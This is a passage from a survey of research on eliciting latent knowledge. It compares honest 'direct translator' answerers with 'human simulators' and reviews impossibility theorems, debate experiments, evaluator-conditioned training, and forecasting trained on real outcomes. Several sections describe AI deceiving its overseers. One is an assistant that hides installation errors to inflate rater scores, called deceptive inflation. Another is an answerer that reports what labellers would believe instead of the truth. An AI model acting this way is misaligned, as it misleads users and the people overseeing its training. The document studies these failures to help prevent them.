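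According to *a problem and three ideas*, a more useful target is a set of labels with no errors that the model can identify. Suppose someone glances into a room, counts the chairs and misses a hidden one. A second person who studies a video of the room misses it too. If the model hasn't inferred that the chair exists, the wrong label does no harm, because a direct translator would give the same wrong number. But if the model has inferred it from the way people walk around the chair, the label penalises the direct translator for giving the correct number.

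By this standard, whether a training set is clean depends on the model. A stronger model may detect mistakes that a weaker one couldn't, so a designer who reuses old labels would have to check them again. The existing model could help, though it would be most useful if it already answers honestly.

Christiano and colleagues mostly set label mistakes aside. They think there are many plausible ways to reduce the error rate until the training set contains no mistakes. They also expect that a method that reliably found the direct translator with perfect labels would still work with a few wrong ones.

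The labeller's choice of wording can also favour an answerer that models her, even when all the labels are true. "Yes", "It's still there" and "The diamond hasn't moved" may all be correct, but only one of them is the label. If the labeller has eight equally accurate ways of answering, an answerer that knows only the facts needs three bits per label to specify which one she used. Over 10,000 labels this comes to 30,000 bits, compared with about 1,400 for the wrong labels above. An answerer that has learned her habits can avoid many of these bits.

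An answerer can learn the labeller's style without becoming dishonest, since it could take the facts from its own model of the world and only the phrasing from her. But training has then built a detailed model of the labeller, which the answerer could also use to predict her conclusions. Tick-box answers avoid most of this problem, as does penalising a longer answer only when it is clearly worse than an alternative.

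### An impossibility theorem and its assumptions

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this reasoning into theorems. They represent training with a *causal influence diagram*, which is a Bayes net with added variables for the AI's decisions and the reward. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the AI knows the variable's value when it decides.

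In the first example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a report that gives temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine isn't in the report, but it influences all three measurements, so the diagram has an arrow from sunshine to each. The developers see the same report as the AI. They can reward a correct answer about temperature, but they can't make the reward depend directly on whether the sun was shining, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. The AI may still be able to make a good guess about the sunshine, and the developers want to hear that guess.

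Another example is an AI trained to judge whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels the training examples and gets all of them right. Later the AI sees code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. An AI that reports whether the code is correct would earn the same reward in training as one that reports what the engineer would conclude, but the two would give different answers about the later code.

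Friedl and colleagues also define honesty by what the AI considers most probable. In symbols, the answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest if, for every alternative *y*′,

Pr_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr_A(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*),

where *o* is what the AI observes and Pr_A gives the probabilities in its model. Since the AI must name a single value, "safe" counts as honest even if the AI is only 51% sure. If an infallible video review rewarded a football referee for each correct decision, his best strategy would be to give his best guess every time. Rewarding true answers therefore rewards honest ones, as long as whatever gives the reward never makes mistakes.

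Their Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator who does make mistakes in training. The mistakes are *learnable* if, for some training question, the AI's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. The first two rows of the table above meet this condition and the third does not. An AI is *robustly capable* if it earns the highest possible expected reward under all the training conditions. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable AI is dishonest. The reward is highest when the AI's answer matches the evaluator's verdict, so the AI does best by giving the verdict it expects, even when its best guess about the truth is different.

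This conclusion is strong because it covers every robustly capable AI, but real training rarely reaches the highest possible reward. A direct translator that misses 2% of the labels isn't robustly capable in this sense, so the theorem doesn't rule out that training might produce one. (The theorem also assumes that the AI's answer affects nothing except its reward, and that the best strategy depends on how the world is.)

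Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who is always right in training but makes mistakes in some other situation. If the training method is *indifferent* between robustly capable AIs, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of one that is honest. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it could output either.

Given that assumption, the result is less surprising than the paper's title. The developers can't rule out any of the robustly capable AIs, including the simulator. The theorem doesn't give the probability that training will produce it. Friedl and colleagues claim in their abstract that no training strategy that uses feedback and depends only on the AI's behaviour can produce an honest AI with certainty, but the theorem establishes this only for indifferent strategies.

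In practice, gradient descent reaches some solutions much more easily than others, even when they fit the data equally well. If it happened to favour direct translators, the naive strategy would work, and this wouldn't contradict Theorem 5.2. But developers have no assurance of this unless they know which solutions training favours. They need experiments on what models learn from flawed labels, or a training method designed to favour honesty.

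Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. In the SmartVault, the predictor would already have a variable for "the diamond is on the pedestal", and an honest answerer could read off its value without any translation. The difficulty of translation is one of the main reasons to expect human simulators, and the theorems can't show how much it adds because the assumption removes it. They do show that the labels don't distinguish an honest answerer from a human simulator even when no translation is needed.

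### When raters see only part of the situation

Many AI systems learn from comparisons instead of labelled answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare two attempts at a task, a model learns to predict which they prefer, and the AI learns to produce attempts that this model scores highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what this procedure rewards when the rater sees only part of what happened.

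Let *s* be everything that happened in an attempt, *G*(*s*) its real value to the rater, and *O*(*s*) the part she sees. From what she sees, she assigns a probability *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)) to each possible course of events *s*′. She then judges the attempt by its expected value under those beliefs:

*G*_obs(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)) *G*(*s*′), summed over all *s*′.

With unlimited comparisons, the procedure learns *G*_obs, up to a constant that makes no difference, and trains the AI to maximise it.

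Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, with invented figures, that a successful installation is worth 10 to the rater, an untouched computer 0, a failure she knows about −5, and a failure she doesn't know about −10. The assistant can also print a long log that proves the installation worked, but having to read it reduces the value to her by 1. When the log is short and shows no errors, she thinks there is a 60% chance of success, a 30% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 10% chance of a hidden failure. She therefore values a short, clean log at 5.

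| What the assistant does | Real value | Value the rater expects |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the software, prints a short log | 10 | 5 |
| Installs the software, prints a long log as proof | 9 | 9 |
| Fails and shows the error | −5 | −5 |
| Fails and hides the error | −10 | 5 |

After a failure, the assistant gets a better score by hiding the error, which makes the rater overestimate the result. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. After a success, the assistant gets a better score by printing the long log, which corrects the rater's underestimate but leaves the rater worse off than if it had printed no log. They call this *overjustification*.

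They prove that, when what the rater sees depends only on what happened, an AI that is best by *G*_obs but not really best must show at least one of these two behaviours. Compared with an AI that is really best, it looks better to the rater on average but has a lower real value, so the gap between its apparent and real value is larger. That gap is the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so it can be larger only if the overestimate is higher or the underestimate is lower.

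Making the rater more suspicious doesn't necessarily help. Suppose that after a clean log she puts the chance of success at 20%, the chance that nothing happened at 30% and the chance of a hidden failure at 50%. She values the clean log at −3, still above the −5 for a visible error. If she instead thinks a hidden failure is 80% likely and success 20%, the value drops to −6, and hiding an error no longer scores better than showing it. But real successes with short logs then also score −6, which gives the assistant even more reason to print long logs.

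Lang and colleagues make the favourable assumptions that the rater judges by expected value and errs only in a regular, random way. They also describe an unrealistic case in which the problem disappears on average, because the rater reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the AI behaves. If the designers know the rater's beliefs, they can sometimes recover the real values from her comparisons, but in other cases several sets of values fit those comparisons equally well.

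The naive strategy would discard the clean logs, because they don't show whether the installation worked. This is sensible, but it depends on the rater knowing that the assistant can hide errors. If she doesn't, she will take the clean log as proof of success and label it confidently, adding a mistake that the model can learn to the training set. Lang and colleagues also leave out AIs that report on their own results, such as one that manages someone's savings and falsely assures him that they are growing. A question-answering AI may present the same problem, since a rater who can't see what happened may have little evidence besides its answer.

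### More than two answerers

Answerers other than direct translators and human simulators could also fit the same labels. Christiano and colleagues mention one that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". They ignore such cases because ordinary training techniques that discourage needless complexity should eliminate them. Other wrong answerers are harder to dismiss because they follow rules as natural as simulating the labeller.

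One of them reasons better than the labeller from the same evidence. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of. A real observer thinks of a few, finds no sign that anyone has exploited those, and concludes the video is genuine. A better reasoner checks all hundred. The limiting case is the perfect reasoner in Christiano's first formula. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* treats this reasoner as something that improved training might produce instead of a copy of the labeller.

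Another answerer predicts what the training file will contain rather than what the labeller thinks. The two usually agree, but if a software fault records "stolen" as "safe", this answerer will say "safe" about a theft that everyone saw. Another might read the predictor's variables but mistranslate them, for example by taking "a viewer will see a diamond" to mean "the diamond is there". Another might ignore the predictor's conclusions and work out its answers from the video in a way that resembles neither a person nor the predictor. It might have no tendency to please anyone and still fail on hard questions, because it could answer the checkable ones without learning more than people know.

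Three example thefts distinguish some of these candidates. In the first, the faked image is perfect. In the second, the faked image contains a faint shadow that the labeller would overlook. In the third, the theft is visible, but the software fault would record the wrong label.

| Answerer | Perfect fake | Fake with a faint shadow | Visible theft, faulty record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the training file | safe | safe | safe |
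| Simulates the labeller | safe | safe | stolen |
| Reasons perfectly from the video | safe | stolen | stolen |
| Direct translator | stolen | stolen | stolen |

If the designer could add correctly labelled examples of the faint shadow to the training set, a simulator of the original labeller would no longer fit the data. The perfect reasoner would still fit, and so would a simulator of whoever supplied the new labels.

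## Getting labels from better-informed people

Someone who knows more than the person watching the video can provide labels that a simulator of that person would get wrong. Christiano and colleagues consider three sources of such labels, each given more help than the one before, and look for a human simulator that would still fit the data.

### The person who planned the theft

The simplest source of better-informed labels is a trusted person who operates the SmartVault by hand and tries to fool an observer watching the camera. The operator, rather than the observer, then provides the label. She doesn't have to be cleverer than the observer, because she chose her actions to have a particular effect. In the example of the camera with 100 weaknesses, she might exploit number 9, while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and believes the video.

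Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 labelled examples in a training set are such thefts. The observer misses all 500, and the predictor misses 10 because the operator has fooled it too. A simulator of the observer then gets 500 labels wrong and the direct translator gets only 10 wrong, so training pushes the model towards direct translation.

But an answerer that checks for all 100 weaknesses also gets only those 10 wrong. Perfect reasoning with human concepts would take too much computing, so Christiano and colleagues suppose this answerer reasons as well as it can from the predicted video. It misses a theft only when the predictor misses it too, so the operator's labels give the direct translator no advantage over it. The two disagree later, when the SmartVault's AI exploits something no person knows, such as a physical effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under seemingly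 harmless conditions.

The operator is also well informed about only part of the scene. She knows she used weakness 9, but may know no more than the observer about anything she didn't plan. If her plan goes wrong without her noticing, her label will be wrong too.

### Help from AI assistants

If the remaining problem is that people don't know about the transistor effect, AI assistants might discover it and explain it to them. Christiano and colleagues call all the ways people improve their picture of the world "doing science", including reading, arguing and running experiments. Assistants could speed this up. The operator would then use her new knowledge to plan thefts and label them as before.

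These labels rule out the thorough reasoner that has only today's human concepts, because it doesn't know about the transistor effect and calls those thefts safe. A simulator can still match the labels if it reasons as well as possible with everything the assistants have managed to explain. The assistants might also mislead people, but Christiano and colleagues assume that the assistants do science well and report it honestly, and argue that the plan can still fail.

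Their reason is that "gradient descent is more efficient than science", or at least may be for some kinds of knowledge. Gradient descent improved the predictor's model of the world without anyone having to understand the changes, whereas science improves people's models only through changes they understand. We have no reason to expect both processes to reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computing. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and a more powerful successor to it might take much less computing to train than a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

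The goal is a method that needs only slightly more computing than training the same AI without it, because developers would have a strong reason to skip anything much more expensive. Suppose the predictor costs $100 million to train and the designer can spend another $10 million on assistants. If explaining everything the predictor has learned would cost $1 billion, some of its knowledge will remain unexplained, and nobody will be able to label the thefts that can't be recognized without it.

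The table shows how each kind of answerer responds to four thefts, assuming that the predictor recognises all of them.

| How the thief hides the theft | Simulates the observer | Reasons well with today's concepts | Reasons well with everything the assistants explained | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsily, so that everyone notices | stolen | stolen | stolen | stolen |
| Through a weakness the observer didn't think of | safe | stolen | stolen | stolen |
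| Through an effect that assistants can explain | safe | safe | stolen | stolen |
| Through an effect that only the predictor has learned | safe | safe | safe | stolen |

Operator labels make the second row of the table checkable, and assistants make the third row checkable too. But a simulator of the best-informed labeller still matches the labels on every checkable row. It differs from the direct translator only on the last row, which nobody can label.

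### Searching for a model that people can adopt

If gradient descent is good at finding predictive models, people could use a similar search to choose what to believe. This idea is called *imitative generalization*, and Christiano and colleagues describe it as even more speculative than using assistants. It has three steps.

1. Define a space of possible changes *z* to a person's model of the world. A change might be a set of notes for her to read.
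2. Train an AI to predict what forecasts a person, with her assistants, would make after adopting *z*.
3. Search for the *z* that makes those forecasts most accurate.

If *P*_H(*v* | *a*, *z*) is the probability that a person who has adopted *z* gives to video *v* after actions *a*, the search looks for the *z* with the highest value of

Σ log *P*_H(*v*ᵢ | *a*ᵢ, *z*), summed over all recorded videos.

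The person then uses this *z* to operate the vault and label what happens.

Suppose the camera freezes in 100 of 1,000 recordings. A forecast that gave probability *p* to what actually happened has a loss of −log₂ *p* bits. Someone who knows only how often the camera freezes gives each recording a 10% chance, for a total loss of about 469 bits. Then she reads a note that the camera freezes whenever the backup generator starts. She can now forecast correctly, with 99% confidence, whether the camera will freeze in each recording, and the total loss falls to about 14.5 bits. The search would select this note over no note, even though no scientist had discovered the connection.

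These labels would defeat the simulator limited to what assistants could explain, because the search is meant to find the best model that can be found with as much computing as was used to train the predictor. But the best model may not include diamonds. Suppose an enormous set of numerical rules forecasts the freezes with a loss of 5 bits, so the search would choose it over the note about the generator. Someone following the rules could say what the camera will show, but not whether the diamond is in the room, because nothing in the rules is recognisably a diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this an *ontology mismatch*, where an ontology is the set of things a model uses to describe the world.

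The search was meant to add facts about transistors and leave familiar objects alone, but it scores models only on their predictions. Once it discards the familiar objects, the person has to work out which parts of the new model correspond to them, as the copies in HCH did when they examined the predictor's variables. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better labels are not enough and that training must also favour translation in some other way.

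### Whether assisted judges label more accurately

Debate and amplification are the best-known proposals for giving labellers AI help. In debate, two AIs argue against each other, and the judge's decision between them becomes the label. In amplification, a person splits a question into parts, as in HCH, but gives them to AI assistants instead of copies of herself, then combines their answers into a label. A new assistant trains on these labels and then helps with harder questions. In both methods, a person should only have to evaluate pieces small enough to judge directly.

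The ontology problem would remain even if these methods worked perfectly. Researchers have run experiments on a more basic question, whether the help makes people's judgments more accurate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited non-experts to judge statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. In one condition, each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In another condition, a single copy argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one, and the judge could question the copy. The experiment had 507 participants across five conditions.

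| Help given to the judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, with groups voting and confident votes counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate were statistically significant, but part of the first gain may be due to the low starting point of 41.3%. Judges who stopped trusting their first answer and guessed would have risen to 50%. The group with one adviser began near 50% and couldn't improve in this way. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate didn't improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

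A designer who used the individual verdicts as labels would get 42% of them wrong. Keeping only the confident verdicts doesn't remove enough errors for the naive strategy to work. Carro and colleagues pooled the judges who had read debates and kept only verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100. This discarded nearly three quarters of the verdicts, and a quarter of the rest were still wrong. If the same arguments mislead most judges, a model can learn the mistakes, and training on them favours a model that simulates the assisted judge.

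*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar difference in an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. The improvement was largest, at 15.2%, among people who already held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19, although a designer would most want debate to help the people whose beliefs were wrong.

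Developers would prefer to use AI judges, because training may need millions of labels. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested such judges on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles with coloured grids, whose answers a program can check. A strong AI wrote and defended an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI labelled the answer correct or incorrect. The comparison condition had no critic. The judge's score averaged its performance on right and wrong answers, so that it couldn't do well by approving everything.

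The critic improved this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, and made no detectable difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often. Approving a wrong answer is the more harmful mistake in training because it rewards the model for flawed work. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge also checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. They caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a developer could save computing by dropping the later exchanges.

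Carro and colleagues also tried AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could have been due to chance.

### Marking each label with its source

A training set may combine labels from observers, operators and assisted judges, and the model usually has to treat them all as equally correct. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a description of the evaluator next to each training example, so the model can learn how the rewarded answer depends on who is judging. After training, the developer describes a better evaluator than any who took part and hopes the model gives the answer that evaluator would reward.

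In the arithmetic experiment, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and a small language model replied that the answer was correct or incorrect. Half of the proposed answers were wrong. The model earned 1 for correcting a wrong answer and *s* for agreeing with it, where *s* represented how much the evaluator liked agreement. During training, *s* varied from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt gave it as a "suggestibility level" between 33% and 100%. In the final test, the prompt gave a level of 0%, which the model had never seen.

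| Description during training | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled, so that it didn't match the reward | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The shuffled descriptions show that extra text in the prompt was not enough. The averages for the correct descriptions combine two different outcomes. In six of nine runs the model learned to follow the description, but in the other three it kept agreeing with users much as it had before training.

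The rewards also made this an easier test than the vault. Whenever *s* was below 1, correcting the user earned more than agreeing, so the evaluator rewarded true answers in about half of the training examples. Over the whole range, agreeing with a wrong answer and correcting it both earned 1 on average, so training did not push a model without descriptions towards either. A model with descriptions could learn to be truthful at levels from 33% to 67% and then only had to stay truthful at 0%. If a faked video fools every labeller, there is no such range to learn from.

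The political experiment came closer to having no good examples. Harris and colleagues trained another small model on responses written from four editorial positions, two progressive and two conservative, and named the position in each prompt. They then asked the model for an "UNBIASED" perspective, which none of the training examples had. An AI grader rated its responses to 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, and judged them even-handed for 64.8% of the pairs, compared with 49.8% when the training prompts had not named the positions.

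Before any training on biased responses, the model scored 82.0% with the same instruction. That training therefore lowered the score by 32 points, and the descriptions recovered a little under half of the loss. This suggests that the model already had some idea of what "unbiased" meant and that the descriptions helped preserve it. The grader and the model that wrote the training responses belonged to the same family, so Harris and colleagues treat the results as evidence only of the effect's direction.

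Neither experiment described the evaluator to the model as perfect, and it isn't clear how a model would respond to that description. Suppose a training set has labels from three groups, described as right about thefts 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, and all three groups call a perfect fake "safe". The designer then asks for the label of an evaluator who is right 100% of the time. All the training labels fit two interpretations of these percentages. If the model has learned to treat them as literal accuracy, its best prediction of the label is its own estimate of where the diamond is, so predicting the perfect evaluator gives the same answer as direct translation. If it has learned that higher numbers mean more careful viewers, it will predict the label of an extremely careful viewer and answer "safe" for a perfect fake.

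Harris and colleagues consider a version of this problem in which a model uses the description only as a clue to which real evaluator is giving the feedback, and so ignores descriptions of evaluators who couldn't exist. They expect models to take even hypothetical descriptions somewhat seriously, because a model can use the information in a description wherever it is unsure about the evaluator, though they say they are uncertain about this. Single-digit sums can't settle the question, since a careful human and an infallible one would give the same answers. A designer could avoid the imaginary evaluator by describing how someone obtained the answer, for example "opened the vault and tested the stone". The model might still learn what such a person usually says rather than what the test would find.

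### Separating what people said from what is true

Another proposal is to distinguish claims from facts throughout the training data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops Scientist AI, a design that Bengio and others proposed in 2025. The training set would represent most text as *communication acts*, records that a certain source said something at a certain time. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the training set would record only that the website made this claim. It would reserve plain factual sentences for direct measurements, the results of computations, proven statements, and hypotheses whose truth the AI has to estimate.

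In this design, whenever the data contain "someone claimed X", the AI must also consider "X is true" as one possible explanation of the claim and give it a probability. A user could then ask either whether the guard would say that the diamond is there or how probable it is that the diamond is there. A human simulator's answer would be correct only for the first question.

Suppose the odds of a theft are even, and then three guards, each right 80% of the time, say that the diamond was stolen. If they checked independently, their reports raise the odds of a theft to 64 to 1. If all three are repeating what they saw in the same video, the second and third reports add nothing and the odds are only 4 to 1. A model that represents each report and its source separately from the fact can learn to tell these cases apart, unlike a model that treats each report as a fact.

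The difficulty is to ensure that the model uses "the diamond has gone" to mean that the diamond is actually missing. If most reports come from people watching videos, the model could predict them better by using the phrase to mean "the video shows an empty pedestal". Bengio and colleagues expect this meaning to fail elsewhere, because it would also have to fit measurements, contradictions, paraphrases and reports from people who had other evidence. Because one fact can explain many claims, they expect a model based on facts to usually explain the data more briefly than one based only on who says what. They state this as an assumption for developers to test, for instance by asking about the same matter both as a fact and as a claim, in several wordings and languages.

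Some indirect evidence suggests that keeping track of truth helps a model predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses news articles in which annotators had marked the events mentioned as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were certainly false, but when one event in an article was false, the chance that another in the same article was also false rose to about 4.3%. A model can use this correlation to improve its predictions slightly. The finding doesn't show that the model would track the truth where the annotators were mistaken.

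Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design only partly solves the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. The AI might hold information in a form it can't express in sentences, in which case no factual question would bring it out. They also specify what sorting the training data must achieve, but don't give a finished procedure for doing it.

The sorting would need care in a case like the SmartVault. "The camera recorded a diamond on the pedestal" belongs among the facts because it reports a direct measurement, and it is true even when a thief has taped a photograph over the lens. If the sorting program shortened this to "the diamond is on the pedestal", the training data would label a false statement as fact every time a fake succeeded.

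## Scoring answers against later outcomes

A faked image may fool everyone who watches the vault's camera today but not a jeweller who examines the stone next month. If the developers wait for the jeweller before scoring the answer, the label no longer depends on what today's viewers concluded. The *resolution* of a question is the later event or ruling that settles it and supplies its label. An answerer that predicts what today's viewers would conclude gets a worse score whenever they are wrong and the resolution exposes the mistake.

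### Turning events into training examples

The procedure has five steps.

1. Write a question with a deadline, a set of possible answers and a named source that will settle it.
2. Pick a forecast date and give the model only information from before that date.
3. Record the probability the model states.
4. Wait for the event, or use one that has already happened but that the model hasn't learned about.
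5. Score the probability against what happened, and adjust the model to improve its score.

Researchers can often score a language model's predictions without waiting for new events, because its training data stop at some date. For example, they can ask a model whose data end a year before last month's election to predict the result. *Future-as-Label* (2026) presents such events as a source of labels that needs no annotators.

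AI models can also write the questions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) started with about 248,000 news articles. One model drafted three questions per article, and another rejected those that the article didn't clearly settle. Further filtering left 52,183 of about 745,000 drafts. A typical question asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, and names an announcement by the parliament as the source. Any news articles given to the forecasting model as evidence were published at least a month before the question resolved.

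One event can supply several examples. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, had a model return to the same question on different dates, search the news available on each date, and give a new probability. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 questions a day about events that have not happened yet, stores the model's forecasts, and uses them for training once the outcomes are known.

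### Why a proper score rewards the real estimate

A *proper scoring rule* scores probabilities so that forecasters get the best expected score by giving their real estimates. The two most common are the Brier score and the logarithmic score.

Let *p* be the AI's real estimate that an event will happen and *r* the probability it reports. The *Brier score* is (*r* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. By the AI's own estimate, its expected score is

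*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise.

The *logarithmic score* is −log₂ of the probability given to what happened, the same loss in bits used earlier for forecasts of the freezing camera. Its expected value is −*p* log₂ *r* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *r*), which is lowest where *p*/*r* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), so again *r* = *p*.

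The table shows the expected scores for an event with a probability of 0.7.

| Reported probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic loss, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | infinite |

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7, but people would say 0.4. A human simulator would report 0.4, for an expected Brier score of 0.30, and a direct translator would report 0.7, for an expected score of 0.21. Lower scores are better, so scoring answers against outcomes favours the direct translator on average, even if nobody knows that 0.7 was the better estimate.

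An answer of 0.7 scores better than the human answer of 0.4 only on average, because the event fails to happen 30% of the time and 0.4 then gets the better score. It takes about 37 independent questions like this one for the expected difference in score to reach twice its standard error. If people would say 0.65 instead, it takes more than 1,300. Scoring against outcomes therefore corrects large human mistakes much faster than small ones.

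Other plausible scores don't give forecasters a reason to report the probability they actually believe. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.0, so exaggerating would improve their expected score. Counting a forecast as correct if it is on the right side of 50% gives the same reward for 51% as for 99%.

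A training algorithm can also distort a proper score. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning. The model answers a question several times, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. A popular version called GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose the forecasts in a group cluster around 90%, the correct probability. Their Brier scores differ about nine times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does, so the division weakens the correction from those cases about nine times as much. Training then pushes the model towards odds of about 81 to 1, or nearly 99%, instead of 9 to 1, according to the formula that Ye and colleagues derive. With more than two possible answers, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or move probability between answers.

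### Language models trained on resolved questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observed this overconfidence in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model headlines from before that date. They used each question only once, because on a second pass the model would already have learned what happened. With standard GRPO and no safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%, compared with 7.9% without the division by the spread.

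Their best system was trained with another algorithm on about 100,000 questions, most of them generated by software, and combined the forecasts of seven runs. They tested it on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities differ from how often the events happen, so it is low if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
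|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The trained system | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket's price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

A share on Polymarket pays $1 if its answer wins, so its price is roughly the probability that traders assign to that answer. The trained system would have done much better by copying this price, which it wasn't given. But its forecasts contained some information that the price didn't. In a simulation that placed one bet on every question, the system made a profit of $52 on $433 of bets, while o1 made $39. Almost all of the profit came from questions where traders put the probability between 40% and 60%.

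Later experiments differ mainly in what else the model learns. The 8-billion-parameter model that Chandak and colleagues trained has to name an answer and give the probability that it is right. When the reward was a Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. If its best guess has a 10% chance of being right, giving that guess with a stated probability of 10% earns only 0.01 more on average than answering "Unknown" with no confidence. Adding a fixed bonus for correct answers reduced the "Unknown" answers to about 4%. The bonus doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still does best by stating the true one. On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, the model got a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times its size.

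Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post with the forecasting company Mantic, reports that GPT-OSS-120B did marginally better than the leading general models after training on about 10,000 resolved questions. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes training a small open model to search as well as forecast, using about 2,100 questions, and reports a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. That lead is tiny, and if these are ordinary scores for yes-or-no questions, both are slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The fall in the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 is more convincing.

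The choice of proper score seems to matter less than using one. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several on 965 test questions. Every trained version had a better Brier score and calibration than the original model. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score, and training on the logarithmic score gave the best logarithmic score and calibration.

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, and improved its score from 0.731 to 0.626. (Their questions often have more than two possible answers, so their scores are higher than Turtel and colleagues'. Spreading the probability evenly over the answers would score 0.771.) They divide a forecaster's shortfall into an *information gap*, due to evidence it failed to find, and a *reporting gap*, between the forecast its evidence supports and the one it reports. Training reduced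 both. A reporting gap isn't the same as dishonesty, because a model can have one either by reasoning badly and sincerely reporting its conclusion or by reasoning well and reporting something else.

### Comparisons with human forecasters

The strongest AI forecasting systems now roughly match the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute warns that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that it has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this its main objection, though the company has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

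Live contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that in September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, with other AIs in second and fifth place.

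These results don't isolate the effect of training on outcomes. The leading system on ForecastBench, from Cassi AI, also retrieves current information and combines several models. Some of the accuracy may come from human traders, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for questions taken from betting and forecasting sites. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August reliably beat that price. Among those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price. An AI that repeated the traders' view would therefore have scored very well on these questions. It would be a human simulator that copies people who are usually right, and it would have nothing to repeat on a question without a market.

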